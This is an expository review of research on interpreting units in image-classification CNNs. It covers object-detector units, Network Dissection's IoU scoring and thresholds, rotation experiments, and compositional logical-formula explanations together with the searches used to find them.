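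*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a unit can have high precision on its top images without responding to every example of the object. The study examined AlexNet trained on ImageNet and used the dataset's class labels in place of workers' judgements. For one unit in fc6, 59 of the top 60 images were Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

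A lower threshold catches more butterflies and also more of everything else. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest informedness:

$$\text{informedness} = \frac{\text{butterflies above threshold}}{\text{all butterflies}} + \frac{\text{other images below threshold}}{\text{all other images}} - 1.$$

The butterfly unit had an informedness of 0.82 for Monarchs. Informedness is twice the balanced single-class accuracy minus one, so the unit's balanced accuracy was 91%, which means it separates Monarchs from other pictures well. At the threshold that gave this score, however, more than 99% of the images that activated the unit were not Monarchs, in large part because only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch. Anyone who used the unit to search a large collection for Monarchs would get mostly false alarms.

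The same researchers also tested seven units from the last convolutional layer of a scene network, VGG-16 trained on Places365. An automatic method had matched all seven to buses. The researchers ran them on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of them labelled as buses. Of the 100 pictures that activated the best unit most, 53 were buses. The next best unit had 45, and chance would give less than one. Nearly every bus picture activated the best unit at least slightly, but so did 49% of the other pictures. None of the seven would pass the 75% rule. ImageNet is a hard test for these units because it consists largely of close-up objects, which are rare in a scene network's training pictures, and because a street picture that includes a bus can carry another label.

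Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a question of terminology. They give strong evidence that a precision of 75% does not measure how reliably a unit finds an object.

In the 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues also compared pool5 units with the outlines of objects in SUN, which tests the units on more than the top 60 images. They report average precision and intersection over union (IoU). Average precision combines precision with the share of the object that the unit finds, over all possible thresholds. IoU is the area where the unit's active region and the object overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

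| Object | Average precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Mountain | 47.6% | 11.3% |
| Building | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Billiard table | 42.6% | 3.2% |
| Sofa | 36.2% | 10.8% |
| Washing machine | 34.4% | 3.2% |
| Fireplace | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| Wardrobe | 12.7% | 4.2% |

"Bed detector" seems a fair name on this evidence, but "wardrobe detector" greatly overstates what the unit detects. Some of the scores may be low because several units respond to different forms of the same object. Places-CNN had six lamp units, each for a particular type of lamp, and nine units for people at different sizes or doing different things. A unit that responds to only one kind of lamp will miss most lamps, even if it detects that kind accurately.

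### Why these objects?

In pool5, fifteen units in Places-CNN responded to buildings, while fifteen in ImageNet-CNN responded to dogs, which make up many of ImageNet's classes. Zhou and colleagues tested two explanations for why certain objects had the most units in Places-CNN.

The network may have more units for objects that appear more often. The correlation between how often an object occurs in the annotated SUN images and the number of pool5 units that detect it was 0.54. Some very common objects, such as walls and windows, are little help in identifying which room a photograph shows, because nearly every indoor scene has them.

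The other possibility is that units form for objects that help to tell scenes apart. The researchers measured how well the presence of each object alone would identify each kind of scene, then counted the scene classes for which each object was the best identifier. The correlation between this count and the number of units detecting the object was 0.84. In separate straight-line fits, this count would account for about 71% of the variation in unit numbers between objects, and the object's frequency for about 29%.

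We would expect this correlation if training on scene labels favours units for useful objects, but the correlation cannot establish the cause. Frequency and informativeness are related, since an object that hardly ever appears cannot be the best clue to many scenes. Large objects with a distinctive look may be both easy for a network to learn and useful for telling scenes apart. SUN also supplied both the measure of informativeness and about half of the images used to name the units, so an object that is rare in SUN was less likely to be rated informative or to have units named after it.

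The number of object units found in a network depends on the images used to look for them. Owens and colleagues examined a network trained to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame. They found 91 object units using video frames and 67 using SUN and ImageNet pictures. Units for babies, in particular, were much rarer with the second set.

Experiments that change the training task come closer to testing whether the task determines what units detect. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* took a network trained on ImageNet, continued its training on Places365, and used automatic labelling to track its conv5 units. Of the 256 units, 139 kept their concept. Among the others, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two more dog units came to respond to horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as "pasture". When a network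 trained on Places was retrained on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. New concepts often resembled the old ones in shape, texture or colour, so what a unit detects depends partly on what it detected before, as well as on the task.

The random starting weights have less effect on the number of detectors. Three networks trained on Places205 from different starting weights ended with similar numbers. Bau and colleagues saw object detectors begin to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the training set. Some units responded to a related concept first. For example, two that ended up detecting cars and aeroplanes had earlier responded to roads.

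Object units can form without scene labels. The network trained on sound, which used no human labels, had 91 object units, compared with 117 in the network trained on Places, 72 in one trained to track things through video and 27 in one trained to estimate camera motion. The networks also differed in the kinds of object their units detected. Owens and colleagues classed 49 of the sound network's units as responding to things with a characteristic sound, such as people and waterfalls, compared with 26 in the Places network. The tracking network's units responded mostly to grass, ground and water.

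These comparisons make it likely that the training task influences which objects units learn to detect, but they do not isolate its effect because the photographs changed too. Places contains more pastures than ImageNet, and home videos contain more babies than either. A cleaner test would train networks on the same photographs with different labels, such as kind of place for one network and time of day for another, and compare the objects their units detect.

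## How is a unit matched to a concept automatically?

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a program to match units to concepts. People outline concepts in a fixed set of images only once. The program then compares each unit's activation maps with all the outlines and names the unit after the concept that fits best. In the 2014 study of Places-CNN, workers instead looked at 60 images for every unit, which is slow for a layer of 256 units and impractical for a network such as ResNet-152, whose last convolutional layer has 2,048.

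### From outlines to a label

The outlines come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which the researchers built by combining five existing collections of annotated images and adding colour labels generated by a program.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE20K |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part |
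| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Computer program |

Broden has 1,197 concepts. The category counts add up to more than that, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. The dataset merges synonyms, ignores positional words such as "left", and includes only concepts with at least 10 images. Most annotations mark the exact pixels that a concept covers, but a scene or texture label applies to the whole image.

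The program scores each unit in four steps:

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and collects the unit's activation maps.
2. It finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the values in those maps exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. Each unit has its own threshold, which puts units with generally large and generally small activations on the same footing.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the outlines, interpolating between the original values, and marks every pixel at or above the threshold as active.
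4. It calculates the unit's IoU with each concept over the whole dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the active region of unit $k$ in image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, and the vertical bars denote the number of pixels. The researchers name each unit after its highest-scoring concept and count it as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04. To describe a whole layer, they count the distinct concepts among its detectors, so ten grass detectors add only one to the total.

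Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels in total and the unit is active on 0.5% of them, or 500 pixels. A concept covers 2,000 pixels, and the unit is active on 300 of them. The two regions together cover 500 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,200 pixels, so the IoU is 300/2,200, or 0.136. The unit easily passes the threshold, although it is inactive on 85% of the concept's area.

The enlarged maps are somewhat imprecise. A map from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 13 by 13 values, or about one for every 17 pixels of the image's width, so even if a unit detected small lamps perfectly, its active region would extend past their edges.

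### How strict is the cut-off?

A cut-off of 0.04 allows fairly loose matches. The unit in the example would reach it with an overlap of about 96 pixels, even with four-fifths of its active area outside the concept. A unit that was active at random would overlap the concept on about 10 pixels and score 0.004, so the cut-off is still about ten times the chance score. Freiesleben calls the cut-off surprisingly low and objects that the paper does not explain the choice.

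Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This is a reason to trust comparisons between networks, but not the label of a particular unit that scores 0.05. Even the best matches are partial, with a highest score of 0.293 among the example units on their project page.

Part of the reason for low scores is arithmetic. The IoU cannot exceed the smaller region divided by the larger one. If a unit is active on a share $u$ of the pixels and a concept covers a share $q$,

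$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(u,q)}{\max(u,q)}.$$

If a concept covers 20,000 of the 100,000 pixels, the score is only 500/20,000, or 0.025, even when all 500 active pixels fall inside it. With $u$ fixed at 0.5%, no unit can pass the threshold for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, however closely its activation follows that concept. A unit also can't pass for a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, because its active region is too large compared with the concept.

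These limits are exact only if the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels used in the calculation. For each concept, the program uses only images with at least one label from the same category, and a unit may be more or less active in those images than in Broden as a whole. The limits should be nearly exact for colours, since nearly every image has colour labels. The eleven colours cover an average of 9% of the pixels each, so the most common ones probably exceed 12.5% and cannot pass.

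The same rule benefits textures. They are scored only on images in the texture collection, so a unit's score for "chequered" doesn't drop if the unit also responds to window panes in street photographs. This may explain why people described one unit in the fourth layer of AlexNet as detecting windows, while the program labelled it "chequered".

The researchers chose the 0.5% activation threshold to bring out specific concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes one unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses. When the program marked a larger share of each unit's values as active, "brown" became the best match for both. A larger active region raises the highest possible score for common concepts and also includes weaker responses, which tend to be less specific. The label "horse" therefore describes what drives the unit's strongest responses,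 although the next layer also receives the weaker ones.

### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on AlexNet trained on Places205. Raters saw 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a word or phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from the program and others from people who had described the same units earlier, and the raters did not know which were which.

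| Layer | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only units for which people had already found a valid description. They exclude 62 of the 256 units in conv5, and labels for those units would probably have been harder to defend. The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where few of Broden's colour and texture terms fit what the units detect.

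In conv5, the layer where the program does best, raters accepted 75% of its labels for object units but only 39% of those for texture units. Raters accepted 96% of human descriptions of the same texture units, so people could usually describe what the program mislabeled. The program's texture labels are therefore less reliable than its object labels, even in this layer.

This check has the same weakness as the 2014 labelling, because the raters saw only each unit's top images. The IoU uses every annotated example, so it better reflects cases where a unit misses its concept, but it also falls when a unit finds the right object but covers only part of it.

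### Are single units special?

A layer with 256 units describes each position in an image by 256 numbers. The same position could be described by 256 different weighted combinations of those numbers without losing information. Earlier work had suggested that such combinations were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, we would learn little from a unit's label about how the network organises information, because almost any combination would have a label too.

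Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They drew a random 256 by 256 rotation matrix $Q$ and replaced the layer's activations $f(x)$ with

$$r = Q f(x), \qquad \text{from which} \qquad f(x) = Q^{\top} r.$$

The second equation recovers the original activations exactly, so a network that computes $g(Q^{\top} r)$, where $g$ is the rest of the original network, gives the same output as the original for every photograph. Each value in $r$ now mixes all 256 units.

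The researchers scored the mixtures as if they were units, and the number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations produced smaller drops. In later tests, the researchers applied ten full rotations to a Places365 network and ten to an ImageNet network, and the count also fell sharply.

A simplified case shows how mixing lowers the score. Imagine $N$ perfect detectors, each active on exactly the 500 pixels of its own concept, with no overlap between concepts. A mixture that draws equally on all of them has its 500 most active pixels spread evenly over the $N$ concepts, so its IoU with any one of them is

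$$\frac{500/N}{1000 - 500/N} = \frac{1}{2N-1}.$$

Each detector scores 1 on its own, and a mixture of two detectors scores 0.33. A mixture of 13 scores exactly 0.04 and fails, because the score must exceed 0.04. A random rotation of 256 units mixes far more than 13 detectors into each new unit, although with unequal weights, some of them negative.

In the experiment, training had aligned nameable concepts with individual units much more often than chance would, which is strong evidence that labels are not equally available in every direction. A likely reason is that the network sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, so the units' axes affect its computation in a way that arbitrary directions do not.

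However, the researchers compared units only with random directions, so a direction chosen to track beds might still do so better than any unit. The experiment also gives no evidence that the network needs labelled units to perform well. To test whether it does, the researchers froze a Places365 network up to pool5 and retrained the later layers with and without rotating the activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

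Some labels still appear after a layer is rotated, which gives an idea of how often they arise without any special alignment. MIT CSAIL, where the researchers developed the method, publishes the raw scores for a rotated conv4 layer on a page titled *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. At least eleven of the 49 "units" match the texture "grid", with scores up to 0.17, and others match trees, grass and road. A score above 0.04 is therefore weak evidence of a dedicated detector, especially for a texture.

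### Which concepts appear in which layers?

Colours and textures dominate the early layers of AlexNet, and objects and parts become common in the later ones, which agrees with the human descriptions. MIT CSAIL's *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists four colours, two textures and "sky" for the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. A first-layer filter is only 11 pixels wide, so the "sky" unit can hardly be recognising sky itself and probably responds to a colour or a smooth change in brightness that is common in skies.

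"Object" labels in the middle layers need similar caution. In conv3 of a network trained on Places, 101 units match a concept, according to MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. Nine of them match grass and seven match trees. Broden classes both as objects, but a unit could detect much of either from colour and fine texture alone.

Units in the last layer match a wider range of concepts, and most of that range develops during training. At training step 12,164, soon after the first object detectors appear, 88 of the 256 units in conv5 already passed the threshold, according to MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, but ten of them matched grass and nine matched sky. By step 1,200,818, only 14 more units passed, but the number of distinct concepts had risen from 29 to 64, according to MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with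 IoU ≥ 0.04*. The best car unit had reached a score of 0.19. Bau and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units generally start as texture detectors and later become object detectors.

### What changes the number of detectors?

Networks trained on Places have detectors for more kinds of object than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba, 2017) gives counts for the last convolutional layer.

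| Network | Training photographs | Units that detect objects | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

The ResNet trained on Places detects more distinct objects than the one trained on ImageNet, but the ImageNet network has more object units in total. The ResNet counts conflict with a criticism by Freiesleben, who writes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units score above 0.04 for any concept. In the Places network, 774 of 2,048 units, or 38%, exceed that threshold, even counting only object concepts. The fraction is small only if one divides the number of distinct objects, 84, by the number of units, which gives 4%.

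The automatic count for AlexNet is lower than the three human counts of object units in the same layer, which range from 114 to 141. The gap is much wider for a network trained to predict sound, in which people had found at least 67 object units. In MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, only seven units match objects, and many of the rest match the texture "banded". The methods used different images and standards, so these counts do not show which is right, and a "number of object detectors" means little unless the counting method is given.

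Deeper networks generally had more distinct detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* ranks ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Their last layers also differ in size, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a new concept. When the researchers divided the number of distinct concepts by the number of units, VGG came first.

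They tested the effect of width more directly by enlarging conv5 of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units. They also replaced the fully connected layers with a simple average of each activation map, so width was not the only change. Accuracy on Places365 fell by about half a point, while the number of distinct concepts rose considerably. Enlarging the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts. Either AlexNet cannot separate more concepts, or separating more would not help it recognise scenes.

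Two common training techniques had opposite effects. Dropout switches off random units during training, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. Without it, AlexNet developed more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to keep them in a steady range. It raised accuracy to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling helps a network rotate its axes during training, much as in their rotation test. They did not test this directly, and ResNet has the most distinct detectors even though it uses batch normalisation throughout.

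Further training on a different dataset changes about half of the labels. When the researchers trained a Places network further on ImageNet, 135 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept. In the opposite direction, 139 units kept theirs and 117 changed. The new concept resembled the old one in shape for 47 of these 117 units, in texture for 31 and in colour for 18. Another 13 units moved to a similar type of object, and 8 had no clear connection between the old and new concepts.

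Networks with more distinct object detectors also tended to provide better features for other classification tasks. This correlation is hard to interpret because the networks form two clusters. Those trained on human labels have more object detectors and higher accuracy than those trained without such labels, so the labels could account for both differences.

### Replacing human outlines with a second network

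Broden limits the method to images that people have annotated. In the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, which assigns concepts to the pixels of any image. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, the web page for that work (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), explains that this lets them examine a network on the kind of images it was trained on. They can also apply the method to networks that generate images, whose images nobody has outlined in advance.

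Bau and colleagues used the segmentation network, trained on annotated scenes from ADE20K, to score every convolutional unit of VGG-16 on the Places365 validation images. They give the number of concepts as 1,825, although the categories in their methods section (335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours) add up to 1,823. Of the parts, 1,340 are the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around each of the 335 objects, and the other 112 are parts in the ordinary sense.

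They also raised the share of values that count as active from 0.5% to 1%. Every score is now computed over all the validation images, so the limits from the IoU formula apply directly, and only concepts that cover between 0.04% and 25% of the pixels can reach an IoU of 0.04. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

| VGG-16 layer | Units | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours |
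|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 512 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 512 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, matches the most object classes, while conv5_1, two layers earlier, matches the most parts. This fits the idea that later layers combine parts into whole objects, but the difference is only three parts, and label counts cannot show that one layer's part units feed the next layer's object units. The new list also has no textures, so a unit that responds to stripes gets another label or none. These counts therefore cannot show whether VGG-16 depends more on objects than on textures.

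Unit 150 in conv5_3 is the researchers' main example. Places365 has classes such as "airfield" and "hangar" but no label for aeroplanes, and photographs in those classes do not always contain an aeroplane. The unit nevertheless matches the segmented aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. This score looks low partly because the unit must be active on 1% of all pixels and aeroplanes are rare. If aeroplanes covered 0.2% of the pixels, for instance, even a unit active on every aeroplane pixel could score at most 20%.

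The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet, whose images VGG-16 had not trained on. They classified a picture as showing an aeroplane if the highest value in the unit's activation map exceeded 23.4. This rule separated "airliner" and "warplane" from the other 998 classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Because ImageNet's labels come from people, the result does not depend on the segmentation network. It is good evidence that the unit responds selectively to aeroplanes, even in pictures unlike those in Places.

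As with the Monarch unit, most pictures above the threshold would still not show aeroplanes. Only about one ImageNet picture in 500 belongs to the two aeroplane classes, so if the unit classified 85.6% of aeroplane pictures and 85.6% of all other pictures correctly, about 84 of every 85 pictures above the threshold would show something else. The unit may also be unusually good, since even the best of the automatically labelled bus units that Gale and colleagues tested had buses in barely half of its top pictures.

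For most units there is no such independent test, and the label depends on the segmentation network. That network's mean IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. An average over hundreds of classes can hide good results on common objects, but many masks must be poor. Mask errors will usually lower a good unit's score, but they can also raise it, because both networks learned from photographs of scenes and may make the same mistakes. If both mistook an empty runway for part of an aeroplane, the error would count as agreement.

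The choice of masks can change scores considerably. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) compares human annotations with the output of several segmentation networks, using logical combinations of concepts as labels. In the first group of activations it reports, the average IoU was 0.077 with human annotations and 0.193 with a segmenter limited to a fixed list of concepts. With five segmenters that accept an open-ended vocabulary, it ranged from 0.189 to 0.276. A unit can therefore score higher because of different masks or a larger vocabulary, without being more selective.

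## What if one word does not describe a unit?

Network Dissection names each unit after the one concept that matches it best, and the match is often poor. The unit may respond to a category that is missing from the list of concepts, such as sports grounds of every kind. It may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, try to capture both cases by describing each unit with a logical formula that can combine several concepts.

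### Building a formula

A formula picks out a region of each image, just as a single concept does. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, "bed AND bedroom" covers only pixels with both, and "water AND NOT blue" covers water except where it is blue. The program can therefore score a formula the same way it scores a single concept, by its IoU with the unit's active region.

Mu and Andreas studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, which has 512 units, in a network trained on Places365. They used the ADE20K images and 1,105 concepts from Broden, and counted the top 0.5% of each unit's values as active. There are far too many possible formulas to score them all, so they used beam search, which extends only the most promising ones:

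1. The program scores every single concept and keeps the ten best.
2. It joins each of these ten to every concept in the list, using OR, AND and AND NOT, and scores the results.
3. It keeps the ten best of the new formulas and repeats step 2 until it reaches the maximum length.

In each round, the program compares about 33,000 formulas (10 × 1,105 × 3). Because it never goes back to formulas it has dropped, it can miss a good long formula if the early part does not score well on its own.

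The best single word for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.049. A formula with ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.169. It uses OR to add seven more places where people play sport, including pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, and AND NOT to exclude football fields and railings. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest word available. The first two additions account for more than half of the improvement, bringing the IoU to 0.121.

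### Why longer formulas score higher

Across the layer, the mean IoU rises from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Some increase is almost inevitable, because adding concepts easily improves a low score.

Let $I$ be the number of pixels where the unit's active region and the current formula overlap, and $U$ the number that either covers, so that the IoU is $I/U$. Now use OR to add a concept that shares no pixels with the formula. Suppose that $a$ of its pixels lie inside the unit's active region and $b$ lie outside. The overlap grows by $a$. The union grows only by $b$, because it already included the active pixels. The score therefore rises whenever

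$$\frac{I+a}{U+b} > \frac{I}{U}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

Suppose a unit is active on 500 pixels, and four separate concepts cover 300 pixels each. The unit is active on 40 pixels of concept A, 30 of B, 20 of C and 10 of D.

| Formula | Overlap | Formula's area outside the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 260 | 40/760 = 0.053 |
| A OR B | 70 | 530 | 70/1,030 = 0.068 |
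| A OR B OR C | 90 | 810 | 90/1,310 = 0.069 |
| A OR B OR C OR D | 100 | 1,100 | 100/1,600 = 0.063 |

Adding B raises the score by more than a quarter, although the unit is inactive on 90% of B. Adding C helps slightly, and only D lowers the score. Unit 106 starts at an IoU of 0.049, so adding any separate concept helps if the unit is active on more than 4.7% of that concept's area. This threshold is about nine times the unit's average rate of 0.5%. A concept chosen at random will usually fall below it, but a search through 1,105 concepts will often find one above it.

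The same rule limits what "AND NOT" can mean. Removing part of a formula's region raises the score whenever $a/b$ for that part is below the current IoU. For unit 106, the IoU was about 0.16 when the search excluded football fields, so the exclusion would raise the score even if the unit were active on 13% of the pixels it removed. Mu and Andreas describe the unit as detecting sports fields "except football fields". The formula shows only that football fields activate the unit too sparsely to improve the score, and the unit could still be active on them 25 times as often as on the average pixel.

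Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object that IoU serves both to choose the formulas and to judge them. In four networks trained on Places365, formulas of three concepts had a higher IoU than single words for at least 99.8% of units. They propose a different measure for judging the result:

$$\text{detection accuracy} = \frac{\text{images where the unit is active somewhere in the formula's region}}{\text{images that contain the formula's region}}.$$

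By this measure, the single word did better for many units.

| Network | Units | Single word scores higher | Three-concept formula scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 56% | 43% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 38% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 54% | 45% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 56% | 43% |

Detection accuracy has the opposite bias. Suppose a unit detects bullrings in 9 of 10 images and tennis courts in 60 of 100. "Bullring" scores 90%, while "bullring OR tennis court" scores 69 out of 110, or 63%, although the longer formula accounts for far more of what activates the unit. The measure also ignores activity outside the formula's region, so a unit that was active everywhere would score 100% for any label. Makinwa and colleagues found that it worked badly for choosing formulas, because it gave 438 of the 512 units in ResNet-18 a single word. It worked better for deciding when to stop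 adding concepts. Used that way, it left 245 units with one word, and the researchers judged that for 179 of these the word summed up the longer formula.

A more direct test would search for a formula on some of the images and score it on others. Mu and Andreas scored their formulas on the same images they had searched, and they describe no check on other images in their main text. When a program compares tens of thousands of candidate formulas in every round, part of the best formula's score will be due to chance, especially if the formula includes concepts that appear in only a few images. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase from 0.049 to 0.121 for unit 106, but it is a more plausible explanation for the last terms of many formulas. For unit 0, "reception OR work surface OR bar" scores 0.106, and adding seven more terms, including "AND NOT bottle" and "AND NOT drawer", raises the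 score only to 0.107.

### Shared pattern or unrelated concepts?

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. They divided the meaningful units into three groups:

- 50 units responded to concepts that are related in meaning as well as appearance. Unit 7, for example, has the formula "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field".
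- 28 responded to things that look alike but have little else in common. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belongs to a unit that seems to detect vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
- 10 responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The percentages depend heavily on judgement. A formula that joins cradles, buses and fire escapes looks like a list of unrelated things unless the inspector notices that they all have rails. Mu and Andreas classed unit 21 as polysemantic because its formula joins bookcases and fire stations. But the formula also includes garage doors, and bookcases and panelled garage doors are both grids of rectangles, so the unit may be detecting a single pattern. People are also good at finding a common theme in almost any set of pictures, so the 69% could be too high. The researchers do not report how often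 different inspectors agreed.

Formulas also make units look more distinct. With single words, fifteen units share the label "pool table", ten share "bed", and only 42% of the labels belong to just one unit. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas are unique, and with ten, all of them are. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the units are highly specialised, but two units that behave almost identically would probably still get different formulas because so many are possible.

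The researchers also tested whether the network predicts more accurately when units with clearer descriptions are active. For each unit, they compared the IoU of its formula with the network's accuracy on the images where the unit was active. The correlation was 0.31, so IoU would account for about 10% of the variation in accuracy in a linear fit. This does not show that describable units make the network more accurate, because they may tend to be active on easier photographs. A pool table, for example, is both easy to describe and a strong clue to the scene. In a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, and the units that were easiest to describe responded to crude cues, such as the word "nobody".

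### What about weaker activations?

A formula based on the top 0.5% of a unit's activations does not describe the rest. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar values, and search for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range. Each search would take about an hour with the original method. They reduce this to under two minutes by estimating the highest IoU each candidate formula could reach and skipping those that cannot be the best.

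They tested ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365. The table shows their results for ResNet-18.

| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Units with a "default" formula | Predictions changed by masking the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

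The range of weakest activations has the highest IoU and the least informative formulas. Most of them are combinations of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and recur in many units. La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of formula for every range in untrained networks. The search settles on such formulas when activations are close to random, and they score high because the regions involved are large. If a unit were active at random on a third of all pixels and a formula covered half of them, the IoU would be 0.25. Scores are therefore not comparable between ranges of different sizes, and a score of 0.25 here cannot be compared with the cut-off of 0.04 in Network Dissection.

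The middle activation ranges are more interesting because many units respond weakly to general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and strongly to more specific ones. The weaker activity often surrounds the object that produces the strongest activity. Unit 455 responds to streets across the ranges, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

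La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five activation ranges and judged about 85% to be polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations alone. Part of the difference comes from a stricter test, which counts a unit as polysemantic unless all its formulas are related. La Rosa and colleagues call the evaluation subjective and treat the numbers as only indicative. Even so, a unit that seems to detect a single concept at its strongest activations can respond to quite different things at lower ones.

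Those lower levels also affect the network's predictions. Masking the activations in any of the upper four ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8% of predictions, and masking only the top 0.5% changed 12.9%. A label for the peak of a unit's activity therefore describes only part of what the later layers use. The masking test does not show which concept in a range was responsible for the changes. Masking the weakest range also changed 9.7% of predictions, although almost none of its formulas refer to anything specific.

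### Does the search find the best formula?

Beam search may miss the formula with the highest IoU, and until recently nobody could tell how often it did. With nearly 1,200 concepts in Broden and three ways of joining them, there are about 15 billion ways to build a formula of three different concepts. An ordinary beam search scores about 54,000 of them.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU. For each partial formula, the program calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension of it could reach, and a lower limit that at least one completion will reach. If one partial formula's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the program can discard the first and everything built from it. The program always works next on the partial formula with the highest upper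 limit, and stops when no remaining candidate could beat the best score found.

The limits depend on how the concepts overlap. Where each pixel has only one label, the program can calculate the effect of joining two concepts exactly. In Broden, the same pixel can be "bed", "bedroom" and "white", so the program has to allow for every possible degree of overlap, and the limits are looser. With these looser limits, the search takes about 96 minutes per unit, about as long as an unguided beam search. A beam search guided by similar estimates takes about two minutes.

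La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two kinds of search on three networks trained on Places365, using Broden's overlapping concepts.

| Network | Beam-search formulas that differ from the best | Mean IoU of those formulas | Mean IoU of the best ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

La Rosa and Gilpin summarise this as 10–40% of formulas being suboptimal, which slightly overstates the problem. In DenseNet-161, 27% of the formulas that differed from the best one had the same IoU and joined the same concepts in another way. So only about 28% of all its formulas had a lower score, and the average gain from correcting them was tiny.

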